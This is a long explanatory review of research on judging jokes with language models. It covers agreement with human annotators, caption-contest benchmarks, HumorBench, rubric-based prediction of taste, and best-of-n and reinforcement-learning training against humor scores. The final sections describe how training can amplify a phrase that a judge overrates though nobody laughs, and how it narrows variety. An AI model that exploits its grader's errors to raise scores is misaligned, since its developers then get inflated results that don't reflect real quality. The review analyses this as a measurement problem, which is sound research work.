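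The result doesn't show that the judge was bad, either. All three people agreed on 31.7% of pairs. If every pair divided people equally strongly, that would imply a split of about 65 to 35, and a perfect judge would match the majority of three about 72% of the time, or on about 43 of the 60 pairs. It would match fewer if some pairs were closer than others. Guessing would match about 30, and random variation in a test of this size is around four pairs in either direction. The researchers would have needed about 285 pairs to have an 80% chance of telling a true match rate of 58.3% from guessing.

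*HumorGen* also reports an alpha of 0.41 for the judge and the three people together, which it describes as moderate agreement. That is too high to be agreement about which of two jokes was funnier. The three people were unanimous on 31.7% of pairs, which means that any two of them agreed on about 54% on average. With chance agreement at 50%, their alpha is only 0.09. *HumorGen* probably calculated alpha from the names of the winning models, as *HumorRank* did, which inflates the result. With the mix of models in these 60 pairs, coin tosses recorded this way would score about 0.38.

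The same problem affects the check in *HumorRank*, where three people compared 90 pairs. Alpha was 0.42 among the people and between 0.43 and 0.46 for Llama with each of them. With nine models in the tournament, coin tosses could produce an alpha of around 0.4. *HumorRank* supports its use of the judge by reporting that one pair of people agreed with Llama about as well as with each other, with no significant difference. But if the people barely agreed with one another on these pairs, matching that level of agreement is a very low standard.

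Comparing a judge with three annotators can reveal serious errors, such as high scores for answers to the wrong prompt, but it can't show that the judge's scores reflect the taste of a wider audience. The annotators in both studies were Master's students, and *HumorGen* picked its three from 12 candidates partly because they agreed with one another. Having the same three people rate more pairs would give a more precise measure of how well the judge matches them, but testing whether it matches anyone else would require more annotators.

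### Agreement between models

Language models often agree with one another about jokes. In *HumorRank*, a second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, repeated all 25,200 of Llama's comparisons and made the same choice in 82.9% of them. On each of the two sets of prompts, the judges put 34 of the 36 pairs of joke-writing models in the same order.

Many of those comparisons were lopsided because they matched GPT-5 against a much smaller model. On the 90 closer pairs that people also judged, alpha between the two models was 0.505, compared with at most 0.46 between Llama and any person. The models therefore seem to agree more with each other than with people, but the gap is only about four to six of the 90 pairs. The oogiri study gives stronger evidence that models share preferences that people don't have, since three models from three companies all overrated the misplaced answers.

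A second model is a weak check on the first because both may have learned the same habits from similar training text. They would then agree as often on their shared mistakes as on their correct answers. The choice of judges can also produce agreement. *HumorGen* tried five models as judges and rejected Gemini 2.5 Pro partly because its rankings were less consistent with those of the judges it kept. Researchers who select judges that agree can't then treat that agreement as independent confirmation.

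A second judge model is still useful for finding problems. If it ranks the systems differently from the first, the ranking depends on the choice of judge. This check was especially important for *HumorGen*, which trained its joke-writing model on jokes that Llama ranked highly and then used Llama to judge the results. When Qwen was the judge, the model's rank was similar.

### Professional joke writers

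The best agreement figures for an LLM judge come from a test built on expert ratings. In *JEST* (2026), Toplyn and Amir collected 80 two-sentence texts and asked seven professional joke writers, with more than 120 years of television work between them, to rate each from 0 (not funny) to 3 (very funny). The writers predicted how a typical American audience would respond, which is a large part of their job, rather than giving their own reactions.

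In one text that Toplyn and Amir give as an example of a 2, a company sells pajamas that look like office clothes, so people can "get fired and go straight back to bed without changing."

The writers differed greatly in strictness, with average ratings ranging from 0.35 for the strictest to 1.74 for the most generous. Alpha for all seven was 0.40. Toplyn and Amir kept the three writers whose ratings were spread most evenly over the scale, which raised alpha to 0.68, and used the median of their ratings as the standard. The three writers' average ratings put the texts in nearly the same order as the averages of all seven, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But the three were more generous: 25% of the texts were not funny under their ratings, compared with 41% under a majority vote of all seven.

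Seven OpenAI models then rated the same texts. Toplyn and Amir measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa that counts a two-point error four times as heavily as a one-point error. GPT-5.1 scored highest at 0.74, followed by GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 at 0.73. The small GPT-5-nano scored 0.29. GPT-5-pro, which does more reasoning before it answers, scored only 0.66, though with 80 texts its uncertainty interval overlaps those of the top models.

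These figures are far above those from the oogiri study, and newer models may well be better judges. But the test is also much easier, because the funny and unfunny texts came from different sources. Toplyn's joke program, Witscript, wrote the responses meant to be funny, while ChatGPT was told to continue the story in a plausible, realistic way. A judge could classify the unfunny texts correctly just by noticing that they contain no joke.

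A judge that can tell jokes from non-jokes perfectly, but has no idea which jokes are better, could score about as well as GPT-5.1. The three writers' majority ratings were 0 for 25% of the texts, 1 for 20%, 2 for 20% and 3 for 35%. Suppose the texts rated 0 were exactly the non-jokes, and the judge gave every non-joke a 0 and every joke a 2. It would get a kappa of 0.75 and a rank correlation of 0.78, compared with GPT-5.1's 0.74 and 0.78.

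GPT-5.1 may not have judged the texts that way, but we can't tell from the overall figures whether a program is a good judge of jokes or can only tell whether a text is a joke. A kappa calculated on the Witscript jokes alone would be more informative. So would a test in front of an audience, since nobody has checked whether the writers' predictions were right.

The newest judge in these studies is GPT-5.3, which Toplyn and Amir tested in March 2026. The results are therefore a poor guide to models released late that year, and a developer who wants to use one as a judge would have to run a new comparison with human judges.

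### Learning a crowd's taste

Developers can train a model on the choices of a particular audience instead of asking a general-purpose model what is funny. The *New Yorker* caption contest provides the best test, because so many people have rated the captions. In the usual version, which Zhang and colleagues gave to paid workers, the task is to tell a top-ten caption from one ranked around 1,000. In 2024, models such as GPT-4 Turbo picked the top-ten caption about 67% to 70% of the time without special training.

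BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a 2025 collection of difficult tests for language models, made the task harder by putting one top-ten caption among ten ranked around 1,000. An equally skilled judge scores much lower on this version. If a judge prefers the better caption in 70% of pairs and follows the Bradley–Terry model, it will pick that caption out of eleven only about 19% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing.

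Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, tried several improvements to the usual version. The models worked from written descriptions of the cartoons, and the team found mistakes in 23.5% of these descriptions. One described two snakes as a turtle and a snake. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70% to 73%. Giving the model explanations of each caption's humor written by the reasoning model o1-preview raised accuracy to 76%, while explanations by GPT-4o itself lowered it to 71%.

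The team also told the models to judge as a particular kind of person, such as a literature student or Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor. Of the nine personas tried with GPT-4o, a female lawyer did best, scoring 76.5%, compared with 73.5% for no persona. The difference is six correct answers out of 200, and the best of nine tries would often be that much better by luck. On a larger set of pairs, GPT-4o scored only 67.3% with the best persona and o1-preview's explanations.

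Training on the crowd's choices made a much bigger difference. Zhou and colleagues took 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons and trained GPT-4o to pick the one the crowd had ranked higher. On 100 new cartoons, it was right 82.4% of the time with explanations and 79.4% without. (Training a model to reason through the incongruity and its resolution, which the next section covers, has reached 76.1%.) On closer pairs, with captions ranked in the 30s and the low 300s, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 63.2%.

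So what GPT-4o lacked was mostly information about this crowd's taste, and training on a few thousand pairs supplied a good part of it. The contest had already collected the votes used to label these pairs. But each pair's label rested on hundreds of ratings, so a developer without existing votes would need to collect far more than 5,580 to reproduce this training set.

Tikhonov and Ivanov tested whether such knowledge carries over to other audiences. They trained their preference model, which they describe with the phrase "Humor Is an Audience", on three sets of comparisons: Reddit votes, judgments by paid raters, and Humor Arena matchups in which visitors picked a winner. A language model first compared each pair of jokes on 17 qualities, such as a clear punchline or dark humor. A simple statistical model then learned how much weight to give each quality. The table shows how often it predicted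 people's choices.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on paid raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The model trained on Reddit votes was excellent on Reddit data but no better than guessing on the other sets. It may have learned what Reddit users find funny, or what gets votes there for other reasons. The jokes also differed between the three sets, so the change of audience may not explain the whole drop.

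The model trained on paid raters' judgments did worst when tested on the same raters' judgments. A lower ceiling on accuracy could explain this, since even a perfect model would score lower if those raters disagreed more or compared jokes that were closer in quality. The model may therefore have learned something general about jokes that its own test was too noisy to show. We can't tell which model is better from accuracy figures on different sets of comparisons.

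The 77% for Humor Arena may be somewhat too high. Tikhonov and Ivanov divided the comparisons into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth. Unless they kept each visitor's votes in the same part, some of the test votes came from visitors whose other votes were in the training data.

They also asked a language model directly which joke was better. It matched people's choices only 32% to 41% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and they don't explain why. If the model really preferred the jokes that people liked less, reversing its answers on the paid raters' pairs would give 68% agreement, more than the trained model's 64%. A fault in the procedure, such as counting refusals or ties as wrong answers, seems at least as likely an explanation. These figures are therefore poor evidence about how well LLM judges work in general.

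### Predicting a crowd and having taste

Zhou and colleagues also tested five well-known experts on the caption contest, including Mankoff. On average, the experts picked the crowd's favorite 78% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the trained model. The experts' majority vote matched the crowd's choice 84% of the time, and Mankoff, the best of the five, scored 85.3%. The team describes the model as matching human experts.

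The experts and the model were tested differently. The experts saw the cartoons, while the model read descriptions of them. The experts always compared the caption ranked first with one ranked 1,000th, but the model's pairs could include any caption from the top ten. Each expert also judged only 50 pairs of this kind, so the difference between 78% and 82.4% could easily be chance.

Even a clear win for the model would not show that it had better taste, because it and the experts had different tasks. The experts had to choose the caption they found more humorous, so an expert who preferred the caption that the crowd ranked 1,000th answered the question correctly, but the test counted the answer as an error. The model was trained on thousands of the crowd's past choices and had to predict the next one.

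An ordinary voter is in the same position as the expert. If every pair splits 70–30, a typical voter matches the majority 70% of the time, so a model with 80% accuracy scores higher than most of the people whose opinions define the correct answer. Similarly, a pollster can predict an election better than a voter who assumes the country shares their preference, without having better political judgment than that voter.

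The advantage also shrinks when the model has to match one person's preference instead of the crowd's. The paid workers in Zhang and colleagues' study picked the top-ten caption 60.8% of the time. If they split in that proportion on every pair, two workers would agree 52% of the time. A model that picked the crowd's favorite 82.4% of the time would then match a random worker's choice only 57% of the time. Such a model could still be useful to a magazine that has to print one caption for everyone.

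A fairer contest would compare two predictors by letting experts study past results and then asking them to guess the crowd's choice. To show that a judge has better taste than the crowd, researchers would have to define better taste, for instance as making choices that readers still enjoy a year later, and then collect those judgments from people.

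## Breaking the judgment into checkable and describable parts

An audience's verdict on a joke is hard to predict, but some parts of it are easier. In the MWAHAHA competition, a program could check whether a joke included the two required words. An LLM judge could check whether the punchline has a second meaning, if the developer lists that in a rubric (a written list of criteria). A model trained on audience votes could then predict the rest of the verdict. A developer can see why a joke failed either of the first two checks, but a single score from a trained model doesn't show the reason. How useful this division is depends on how much of an audience's taste can be written into programs and rubrics.

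### Matching, ranking and explaining captions

*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* tests three abilities with material from the *New Yorker* caption contest. In the matching test, a model has to pick a cartoon's caption from five options, four of which were finalists for other cartoons. In the ranking test, it has to pick which of two captions for the same cartoon the editors or the crowd preferred. In the third test, it has to explain why a caption is funny.

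The table shows how often people and models chose correctly in the first two tasks. The people were two of the researchers and someone familiar with the project. They saw the cartoons, while GPT-4 worked from written descriptions. The last column shows results for T5, an older language model the researchers trained on the captions alone.

| Test | Guessing | People | GPT-4 | T5, captions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
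| Matching a caption to its cartoon | 20% | 94.0% | 84.5% | 19.4% |
| Picking the crowd's favorite | 50% | 83.7% | 73.3% | 59.4% |
| Picking the editors' finalist | 50% | 64.6% | 68.2% | 64.5% |

The three people could nearly always tell which caption belonged to a cartoon, but they picked the editors' finalist less than two-thirds of the time. They evidently understood the jokes but had different taste from the editors.

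T5's results also show that matching captions to cartoons and predicting the editors' choices are separate tasks. Without the cartoon, T5 could only guess at matching, but it predicted the editors' choices as well as the people did. Adding descriptions of the cartoons raised its matching score to 70.8%, but its score on the editors' choices only to 65.6%. Some of what it learned from the captions' wording may reflect the magazine's copy-editing rather than the editors' taste.

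For the explanation test, crowd workers compared GPT-4's explanations of 130 captions with those written by one of the researchers, and preferred the researcher's in 67.7% of pairs. When all three workers on a pair chose the human explanation, GPT-4 had usually misread the scene. In one cartoon, two cave people in a hole look at a man in a cave, and one says he isn't a fan of modern architecture. GPT-4 misidentified the hole as the modern architecture.

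### HumorBench

Preference votes are an awkward way to score explanations, because a worker may prefer one for its style. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents HumorBench, a test that instead checks each explanation for specific facts. In one cartoon, a politician at a podium addresses woodland animals, with the caption "As a weasel, I need your vote." A correct explanation has to mention that people call politicians weasels and that the word here also means the animal. The test has 499 such facts for about 300 cartoons, and GPT-4o decides whether an explanation covers each one.

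An element is true or false of the joke whether or not the reader laughs, so HumorBench has something close to ground truth for part of humor. This is partly because the researchers filtered the elements. They started with 655, had GPT-4o grade sample explanations ten times, and rewrote or dropped the elements that it graded inconsistently. This makes the scores more repeatable, but it favors the parts of a joke that a language model can easily check.

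OpenAI's o3 covered 87.5% of the elements, and several other leading models of the time covered about 80%. On the 100 elements that models missed most often, o3 scored about 60%, though that score is low partly because the elements were chosen based on the models' own failures. In one caption, a distressed elf reads a message from Santa that "goes way, way beyond jolly." No model explained that Santa is a boss making an inappropriate advance. These scores are from mid-2025. Newer versions of a model generally beat older ones on HumorBench, so current models would probably do better.

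GPT-4o's verdicts matched human verdicts 92% of the time. It passed about 15% of the explanations it should have failed, and failed about 6.5% of those it should have passed. For strong models, these errors are more likely to make the scores too low than too high, although Narad and colleagues conclude that the scores are upper bounds. If most explanations are good, the grader has many more chances to fail a good one than to pass a bad one. With these error rates, a model that really covered 92% of the elements would score about 87.5%. The errors would inflate the score only if the true rate were below roughly 69%. However, the grader also ignores extra material, so an explanation that offers several readings of a joke can pass if one of them is right.

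The results for o3 show that a model can be much better at understanding jokes than at predicting how people will receive them. It scored 87.5% on HumorBench and matched captions to cartoons 83.3% of the time in tests reported in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*. In the same paper, it picked a top-ten caption over one ranked around 1,000 only 69% of the time, and did little better than guessing when choosing between a caption ranked in the 30s and one in the low 300s. Noise in the crowd's choices can't explain all of this gap, because the GPT-4o that Zhou and colleagues trained on those choices reached 82.4% when comparing top-ten captions with those ranked around 1,000.

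The two abilities also seem to improve for different reasons. R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained to reason using only science, mathematics and similar problems, explained jokes much better than the model it started from. Reasoning ability helped less with ranking. With the same prompts and aids, the reasoning model o1 scored 69% on Zhou and colleagues' easier pairs, compared with 67.3% for GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model.

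Good explanations don't improve ranking much either. A humor expert approved more than 85% of the explanations that o1-preview wrote for the same study, yet they raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only three points. o1-preview's prompt may have limited their value. It described every caption as the winner and asked why it was funny, so the worse caption in each pair also got an argument in its favor.

### Incongruity-resolution supervision

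*Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* tries to connect the two abilities by training a model to work through the joke before it chooses. The method, called incongruity-resolution supervision, starts from Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that can read images, and has three stages:

1. **Incongruity modeling.** The model continues its original training, which is to predict the next word, on 6.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words). About 70% of them come from podcasts, panel discussions and commentaries about cartoon captions, and most of the rest is general text.
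2. **Resolution modeling.** The model learns to imitate 5,163 examples of step-by-step reasoning. Each describes the scene, finds what is odd about it, considers how each caption makes sense of the oddity, and picks one. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning from human descriptions of the cartoons, GPT-4o rephrased it, and people corrected examples that automatic checks had flagged.
3. **Preference alignment.** The model answers each question three times. A formula scores the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that scored above the average of the three.

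The formula in the third stage is

R = 0.4 × accuracy + 0.2 × format + [0.2 × perception + 0.2 × style, if the answer is correct]

A program can check whether the model chose the right caption and whether it put its reasoning and answer in the required places. A small language model judges the other two parts, perception and style. For perception, it is given up to ten notes on what is in the cartoon and checks how many the reasoning mentions. For style, it answers five yes-or-no questions based on a caption writer's guide. These cover everyday phrasing, punctuation, wordplay, metaphor and whether the punchline comes at the end.

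Suppose an answer is correct, has the right format, mentions nine of ten notes and meets four of the five style criteria. If the judge's scores count as fractions, its reward is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.94. A wrong answer in the right format gets only 0.2, so the model can't earn more by arguing persuasively for the wrong caption.

The perception reward is a simple way to credit a model for matching what people noticed. Narad and colleagues suggest using HumorBench's elements in a similar way. The elements would probably be a better target, since a model can mention all ten objects in a cartoon without explaining the joke.

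A less obvious flaw is that the style reward, with a consistent judge, would teach the model nothing about which reasoning is better. The judge is instructed to assess the caption the model selected, and only correct answers earn the bonus. All correct answers to a question select the same caption, so a consistent judge would give them the same style score. The reward for a correct answer would only be larger on questions where the right caption is stylish.

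The style criteria also miss a lot of what makes a caption good. The paper's example of good style, for a picture of two people reading a book together, is "I guess we're not on the same page... literally." It meets four of the five criteria, but an editor could easily reject it.

### The 76.1% result and the human comparison

*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* includes a ranking test that pairs finalists and crowd favorites with other entries. On 385 of these pairs, the largest trained model chose the preferred caption 76.1% of the time (95% interval 71.7% to 80.3%), compared with 55.6% for the same model before training and 62.9% for o3. When the choice was between a top-ten caption and one ranked around 1,000, the trained model scored 62.6%, less than o3. On pairs ranked closer together, it scored 50.9%, no better than guessing.

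The uneven results suggest that the model learned something specific to the first test. Earlier results with T5 showed that the wording of the captions alone gives away part of the answer on that test, and the new model trained on nearly 3,000 ranking examples. Testing the new model without the cartoons could show how much it relies on wording.

The paper also reports that the model surpassed non-expert humans, who scored 65.6%. Those humans were 21 unpaid graduate students from the researchers' own group, and each answered 15 ranking questions. One hard question among 15 can lower the average by almost seven points. On matching, the students scored 53.0%, while the three people in the original study scored 94.0%. Either the students got much harder questions, or they knew or cared much less about these cartoons. The original three also scored 83.7% at picking the crowd's favorites, which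 beat the new model, although they did worse on the editors' choices. The model therefore outscored one small group of students who answered 15 questions each, which is weak evidence that it would outscore people in general.

### Which parts of the training helped

The researchers tested combinations of the three stages on the smallest version of the model:

| Stages used | Matching | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
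| None | 42.7% | 55.1% |
| 1 (reading about captions) | 41.0% | 51.7% |
| 2 (imitating reasoning) | 47.0% | 56.9% |
| 3 (rewards) | 56.7% | 59.0% |
| 1 and 2 | 49.0% | 56.9% |
| 1 and 3 | 46.0% | 52.0% |
| 2 and 3 | 57.3% | 58.2% |
| All three | 59.7% | 64.4% |

The paper calls the second stage the main source of improvement, but in the table the third stage alone raised matching by 14 points, compared with about 4 for the second. The ranking results are less clear because each figure has a margin of error of about five points. The full method probably improves ranking, but most differences between the partial versions could be due to chance.

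The researchers also tested the parts of the reward formula, starting from a model that had completed the first two stages. With rewards for accuracy and format only, ranking accuracy was 58.0%. Adding the perception and style rewards, with the same weight as accuracy, raised it to 59.7%. Changing the weights to those in the formula above raised it to 64.4%, so adjusting the weights apparently helped more than adding the two judges. The researchers used these benchmark results to choose the weights, so the 64.4% may be partly due to chance.

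### Better-looking reasoning and better verdicts

The trained models also produce reasoning that looks better. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the medium-sized model's reasoning on ranking questions for qualities such as finding the incongruity and comparing the captions. The average score was 0.38 out of 1, up from 0.32 for the original model prompted to reason step by step. Accuracy also rose, from 57.7% to 68.1%.

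The training rewarded correct choices directly, so the model's better choices may not come from better reasoning. A model could learn which captions tend to win and separately learn to write a convincing analysis. Some of the reasoning it learned to imitate was written to justify an answer already supplied, since the prompt for DeepSeek-R1 could include the right answer and ask it to support that answer "with strong reasoning."

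Other results from the paper suggest the link is weak. Rewarding the small model for mentioning what is in the cartoon lowered its matching accuracy from 60.7% to 58.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. In another example, the small model recognized a reference to Superman but then claimed that the position of a doctor's stethoscope mirrored Superman's flying pose. The researchers count this as an invented detail, but it would have impressed a reader who checked only whether the explanation sounded specific.

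Zhou and colleagues came closer to a causal test by training GPT-4o on the same choices with and without explanations. The explanations added about three points, while most of the gain came from learning the crowd's choices. To test the quality of the reasoning itself, a researcher could remove the key insight from each explanation, keep its length and tone, and see whether the model's choices get worse.

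### Programs, rubrics and full text

Spangher and colleagues measured how much of people's taste programs and rubrics can capture, in humor and six other fields: mathematics, software, law, academia, journalism and fiction. Their dataset contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments, which they divided into 42 prediction tasks. The judgments are decisions that people had already made, such as accepting a paper, awarding a prize or upvoting a joke.

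For each task, they trained three kinds of model to predict these decisions:

- The first used only the results of programs. For software, one program checks whether a change breaks any tests that used to pass.
- The second also used rubric scores from an LLM judge. For fiction, one criterion is whether the prose has a rhythm that holds up when read aloud.
- The third could use the full text as well as the scores, so it could learn patterns that no criterion describes.

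They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5. To find how much of the predictable preference people could put into words, they compared the second and third models:

share = (AUC with programs and rubrics − 0.5) / (AUC with full text − 0.5)

For upvotes on Reddit stories, the two AUCs were 0.665 and 0.792, so the share was 0.165/0.292, or 57%. The paper calls the remaining 43% the articulability gap.

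The gap would be meaningless if the researchers had overlooked good criteria, so they used four automatic methods to search for them. In one, a language model reads texts and the decisions about them, then proposes criteria that might separate the winners from the losers. The researchers also drew on a collection of 53,413 criteria from existing rubrics, guides and community rules.

They then estimated what they had missed with capture–recapture, a technique that ecologists use to count animals. An ecologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, and later catches some more. If nearly all the fish in the second catch have marks, few unmarked fish are left. Similarly, if a new round of searching mostly turns up known criteria, few are left to find. Let μ be the fraction of proposals in the last round that were new, and G the improvement in AUC from that round. The estimated value of all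 the undiscovered criteria is at most

G × μ / (1 − μ)

This is the total that further rounds would add if each added μ times as much as the one before. For example, if the last round added 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new (μ = 0.2), all further rounds together would add about 0.001. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated limit was 0.668.

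The estimate assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first. The researchers checked this by stopping past searches early and comparing the estimate with what the later rounds had added, and the assumption held in all 30 cases. But the ecologist's method can't count criteria that the search would miss no matter how many rounds it ran, such as one that a comedian would think of but language models never propose.

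### Controls for spurious variables

The full-text model could also widen the gap for reasons unrelated to taste. If jokes posted at a busy hour get more upvotes and mention current events more often, the model can use those mentions to predict upvotes.

Spangher and colleagues looked for such spurious variables in three ways. They tested whether a feature reflected something outside the text, for instance by scrambling the words and checking whether the model could still predict the outcome. They tested whether it was a side effect of something else, as when horror prompts attract both first-person stories and upvotes. Finally, they asked a language model whether the feature was related to quality. They deleted some spurious features from the texts, compared only texts that matched on others, and subtracted the influence of the rest from the models' scores.

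To test the detection, the researchers planted false clues, such as a footnote mark on 55% of the successful jokes and 15% of the unsuccessful ones, and detected all of them. But real spurious variables may be subtler than a footnote mark. For the Reddit stories, controlling for about 70 such variables lowered the full-text model's AUC by about 0.05. Even so, the researchers put the gap for these stories at 34–43%.

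### The humor results

The paper's two descriptions of humor seem to conflict. One passage groups humor with fiction and peer review, where criteria capture only 61–85% of predictable preference, compared with at least 85% in the other four fields. The next sentence calls humor "highly articulable", and a footnote adds that jokes can apparently be explained in words.

The two statements fit together if humor is near the top of the lower group. The criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference in upvotes on the Reddit forum r/Jokes, which is right at the boundary. The researchers considered this high because they had expected humor to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. The grouping is also rough, since mathematics is in the upper group even though its gap reaches 26% on some tasks.

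The 85% applies only to r/Jokes. The other humor tasks include predicting which of 72 *Saturday Night Live* sketches aired, which jokes won awards and which posts moderators removed. Moderators may remove a funny joke because it breaks a rule, so these tasks don't all measure funniness. The r/Jokes task has by far the most data of any humor task, with 384,000 jokes and 76 million votes, but upvotes also depend on how many people see a joke.

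The 85% figure is a share of what the full-text model could predict, which may not be much, so it doesn't mean that a rubric can predict most of what people find funny. The strongest single criterion had an AUC of 0.613, so it ranked a successful joke above an unsuccessful one about 61% of the time.

That criterion was "virality/shareability", which nearly restates the question. A judge can't apply it without already knowing what people like to share, and a language model has learned much of that from its training data. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as articulable depends on the judge. The phrase works for an LLM judge but would be little help to a newcomer trying to write jokes. The second-best criterion, "misdirection/reveal" (AUC 0.607), is more informative and describes much the same process as incongruity and its resolution.

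In humor, programs captured only 34% of what programs and rubrics captured together, the lowest figure of the seven fields. A developer can therefore use programs to enforce the rules of a joke competition, but will need an LLM judge or human votes for most of the rest.

### What selection by rubric loses

Leaving out part of people's taste matters more when a developer uses the criteria to choose between texts. Spangher and colleagues first tested this on real decisions in which people had picked one text from a group, such as the best answer to a question. In 13 of 16 tasks, the full-text model matched people's choices more often than the rubric model did.

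They then had language models write 18 new responses to each prompt, and added responses by people. The full-text model and the rubric model each ranked the whole pool. The full-text model's top-ranked response averaged about the 70th percentile of the rubric model's ranking, while the rubric model's top-ranked response averaged only about the 60th percentile of the full-text model's ranking. A random pick would average the 50th. Selecting by stated criteria therefore matched the unstated preference less well than selecting by unstated preference matched the stated criteria.

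For a prompt about a necromancer, the rubric model chose a scene between a master and an apprentice that scored full marks for rising tension and payoff and zero for voice. The full-text model chose a first-person account with no dialogue, which got the opposite scores. Each model ranked the other's choice around tenth out of 22.

The design explains part of this asymmetry, because the full-text model receives the rubric scores but the rubric model has no access to what the full-text model has learned. Nobody asked people which of the new texts they preferred, so the experiment doesn't show that the full-text model's choices were better. The experiment also tested only selection from finished texts, not training a model to write for the rubric.

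The size of the gap is a poor guide to the damage, so the small gap on r/Jokes shouldn't reassure joke writers. On a mathematics forum, the gap was smaller for accepted answers than for votes, yet selecting by rubric did more damage for accepted answers (0.068 compared with 0.014). A small error can change the winner when the candidates are close, and a program that writes 50 jokes for one prompt will usually produce several that are about equally good.

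### Weak rubrics or unstated taste

The improvements that the researchers tested or estimated would not close the 0.127 gap for the Reddit stories, which suggests that the gap reflects the limits of language and not just the quality of the rubrics. Rewording the criteria for each judge added at most 0.05 to the AUC, and the researchers estimate that an ideal judge would add at most 0.031. Other ways of combining the scores made no difference.

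The reply is weaker for jokes. If criteria capture 85% of the predictable preference on r/Jokes, the full-text model leads by less than 0.05 unless its AUC is above 0.83. According to the paper, that model stays ahead in every task even with ideal criteria and judges, but a modest error in the estimates could remove most of a lead this small.

Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that no expert wrote a rubric for the study, so their estimated limits apply only to criteria that software collected or proposed. This is the most important weakness, because experts may know things that neither a language model nor an existing guide would provide.

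The other objection is that spurious variables remain. The researchers tried to reconstruct the full-text model's scores from the criteria and found that the part they couldn't reconstruct explained 85% of the gap for the Reddit stories. So the model uses information the criteria lack, but that information could as easily be an undetected spurious variable as taste.

The same doubt applies to their finding about crowds. In a comparison of 28 of the tasks, gaps were largest for community votes and smallest for expert selections, and they tended to grow with the number of judges. The researchers see this as a sign of norms that a group shares but can't state. But community votes also depend most on timing and exposure, so leftover spurious variables could produce the same pattern.

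Two annotators examined texts that the full-text model rated much higher than the rubric model did, and often found clear writing, a twist or a new idea. This supports the view that the full-text model had learned something about quality. But nothing the researchers derived from these observations closed more than 0.025 of any gap. A judge may need to have read thousands of other jokes to know whether a twist is new, and a rubric item such as "a surprising twist" doesn't replace that reading.

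Professional comedy writers could help settle the question for humor by writing their own rubric for r/Jokes. If their rubric closed the gap, the automatic criteria would be the problem. If it didn't, researchers could show the jokes to new readers in random order, with the votes hidden, and check whether the full-text model still predicted these readers' preferences better than the rubric did.

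## Training models against a humor score

A developer can use a judge's scores to get funnier jokes in two ways. Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n jokes without changing the model that writes them. Reinforcement learning trains that model to be more likely to produce the kinds of jokes that score well. In 2022, *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* suggested training a caption writer this way, using models that rank *New Yorker* captions to supply the reward. Several teams have since tried similar training, and most got higher scores without good evidence that the jokes were funnier.

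### Best-of-n selection

*BAHAHA at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Arora, Arowolo and Hoblitzell, 2026) describes a typical selection system from the MWAHAHA competition. The system uses a language model, without further training, to write jokes in the styles of several comedians, and a smaller model trained on synthetic ratings to assess them.

How much selection helps depends on the judge. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, which here means the average rating a large audience would give. That is close to the 0.27 that Sakabe and colleagues found for the best of their LLM judges. If scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution, then

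expected gain in quality = correlation × expected height of the best score

Both heights are in standard deviations above the average joke. The highest of 16 scores is 1.77 standard deviations above average, so the joke with that score is 0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53 standard deviations better than average.

| Jokes written | Height of the best score | Gain in quality, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 |
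| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

A gain of 0.53 means the selected joke would be better than a randomly chosen one about 65% of the time. With a perfect judge, the figure would be 94%. Each additional joke helps less, and going from 16 to 1,000 jokes less than doubles the gain.

The calculation assumes that the highest scores are as trustworthy as ordinary ones. Suppose instead that one joke in 10,000 contains a phrase that the judge gives a top score but that makes nobody laugh. A batch of 16 jokes will include such a joke only 0.16% of the time, but a batch of 10,000 will include at least one 63% of the time. A developer who picks the highest-scoring joke from a larger batch is therefore more likely to pick one that the judge scored wrongly.

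### Reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments in this section use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

1. The writer produces a group of jokes for the same prompt, often eight.
2. The judge scores each one.
3. A program subtracts the group's average score from each joke's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the joke's advantage.
4. Training makes jokes with a positive advantage more likely and jokes with a negative advantage less likely.
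5. The updated writer starts again with new prompts, for hundreds of rounds.

If four jokes score 4, 5, 5 and 6, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Scores of 4.9, 5, 5 and 5.1 give the same advantages. So when a judge can hardly tell the jokes in a group apart, training gives the judge's random errors as much weight as it would give real differences in quality.

Unlike best-of-n selection, reinforcement learning also compounds the judge's mistakes. Once a joke with the misleading phrase turns up, training makes that phrase more common in later rounds. The estimate of 0.53 then no longer applies, because the writer's jokes have stopped resembling the ones used to measure the judge's accuracy.

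The same process reduces variety. If one joke scores 7.1 and twenty others score 7.0, the writer gets the highest average reward by telling the first one every time. Developers often add a penalty, usually called a KL penalty, for departing from the original model. The ideal solution then multiplies each joke's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The extra 0.1 points multiply the first joke's probability relative to each of the others by 1.2 when β is 0.5, and by 7.4 when β is 0.05. ChatGPT had been through reinforcement learning when it repeated the same 25 jokes, but that alone doesn't show that the training caused the repetition.

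### Writing jokes for GPT-4.1

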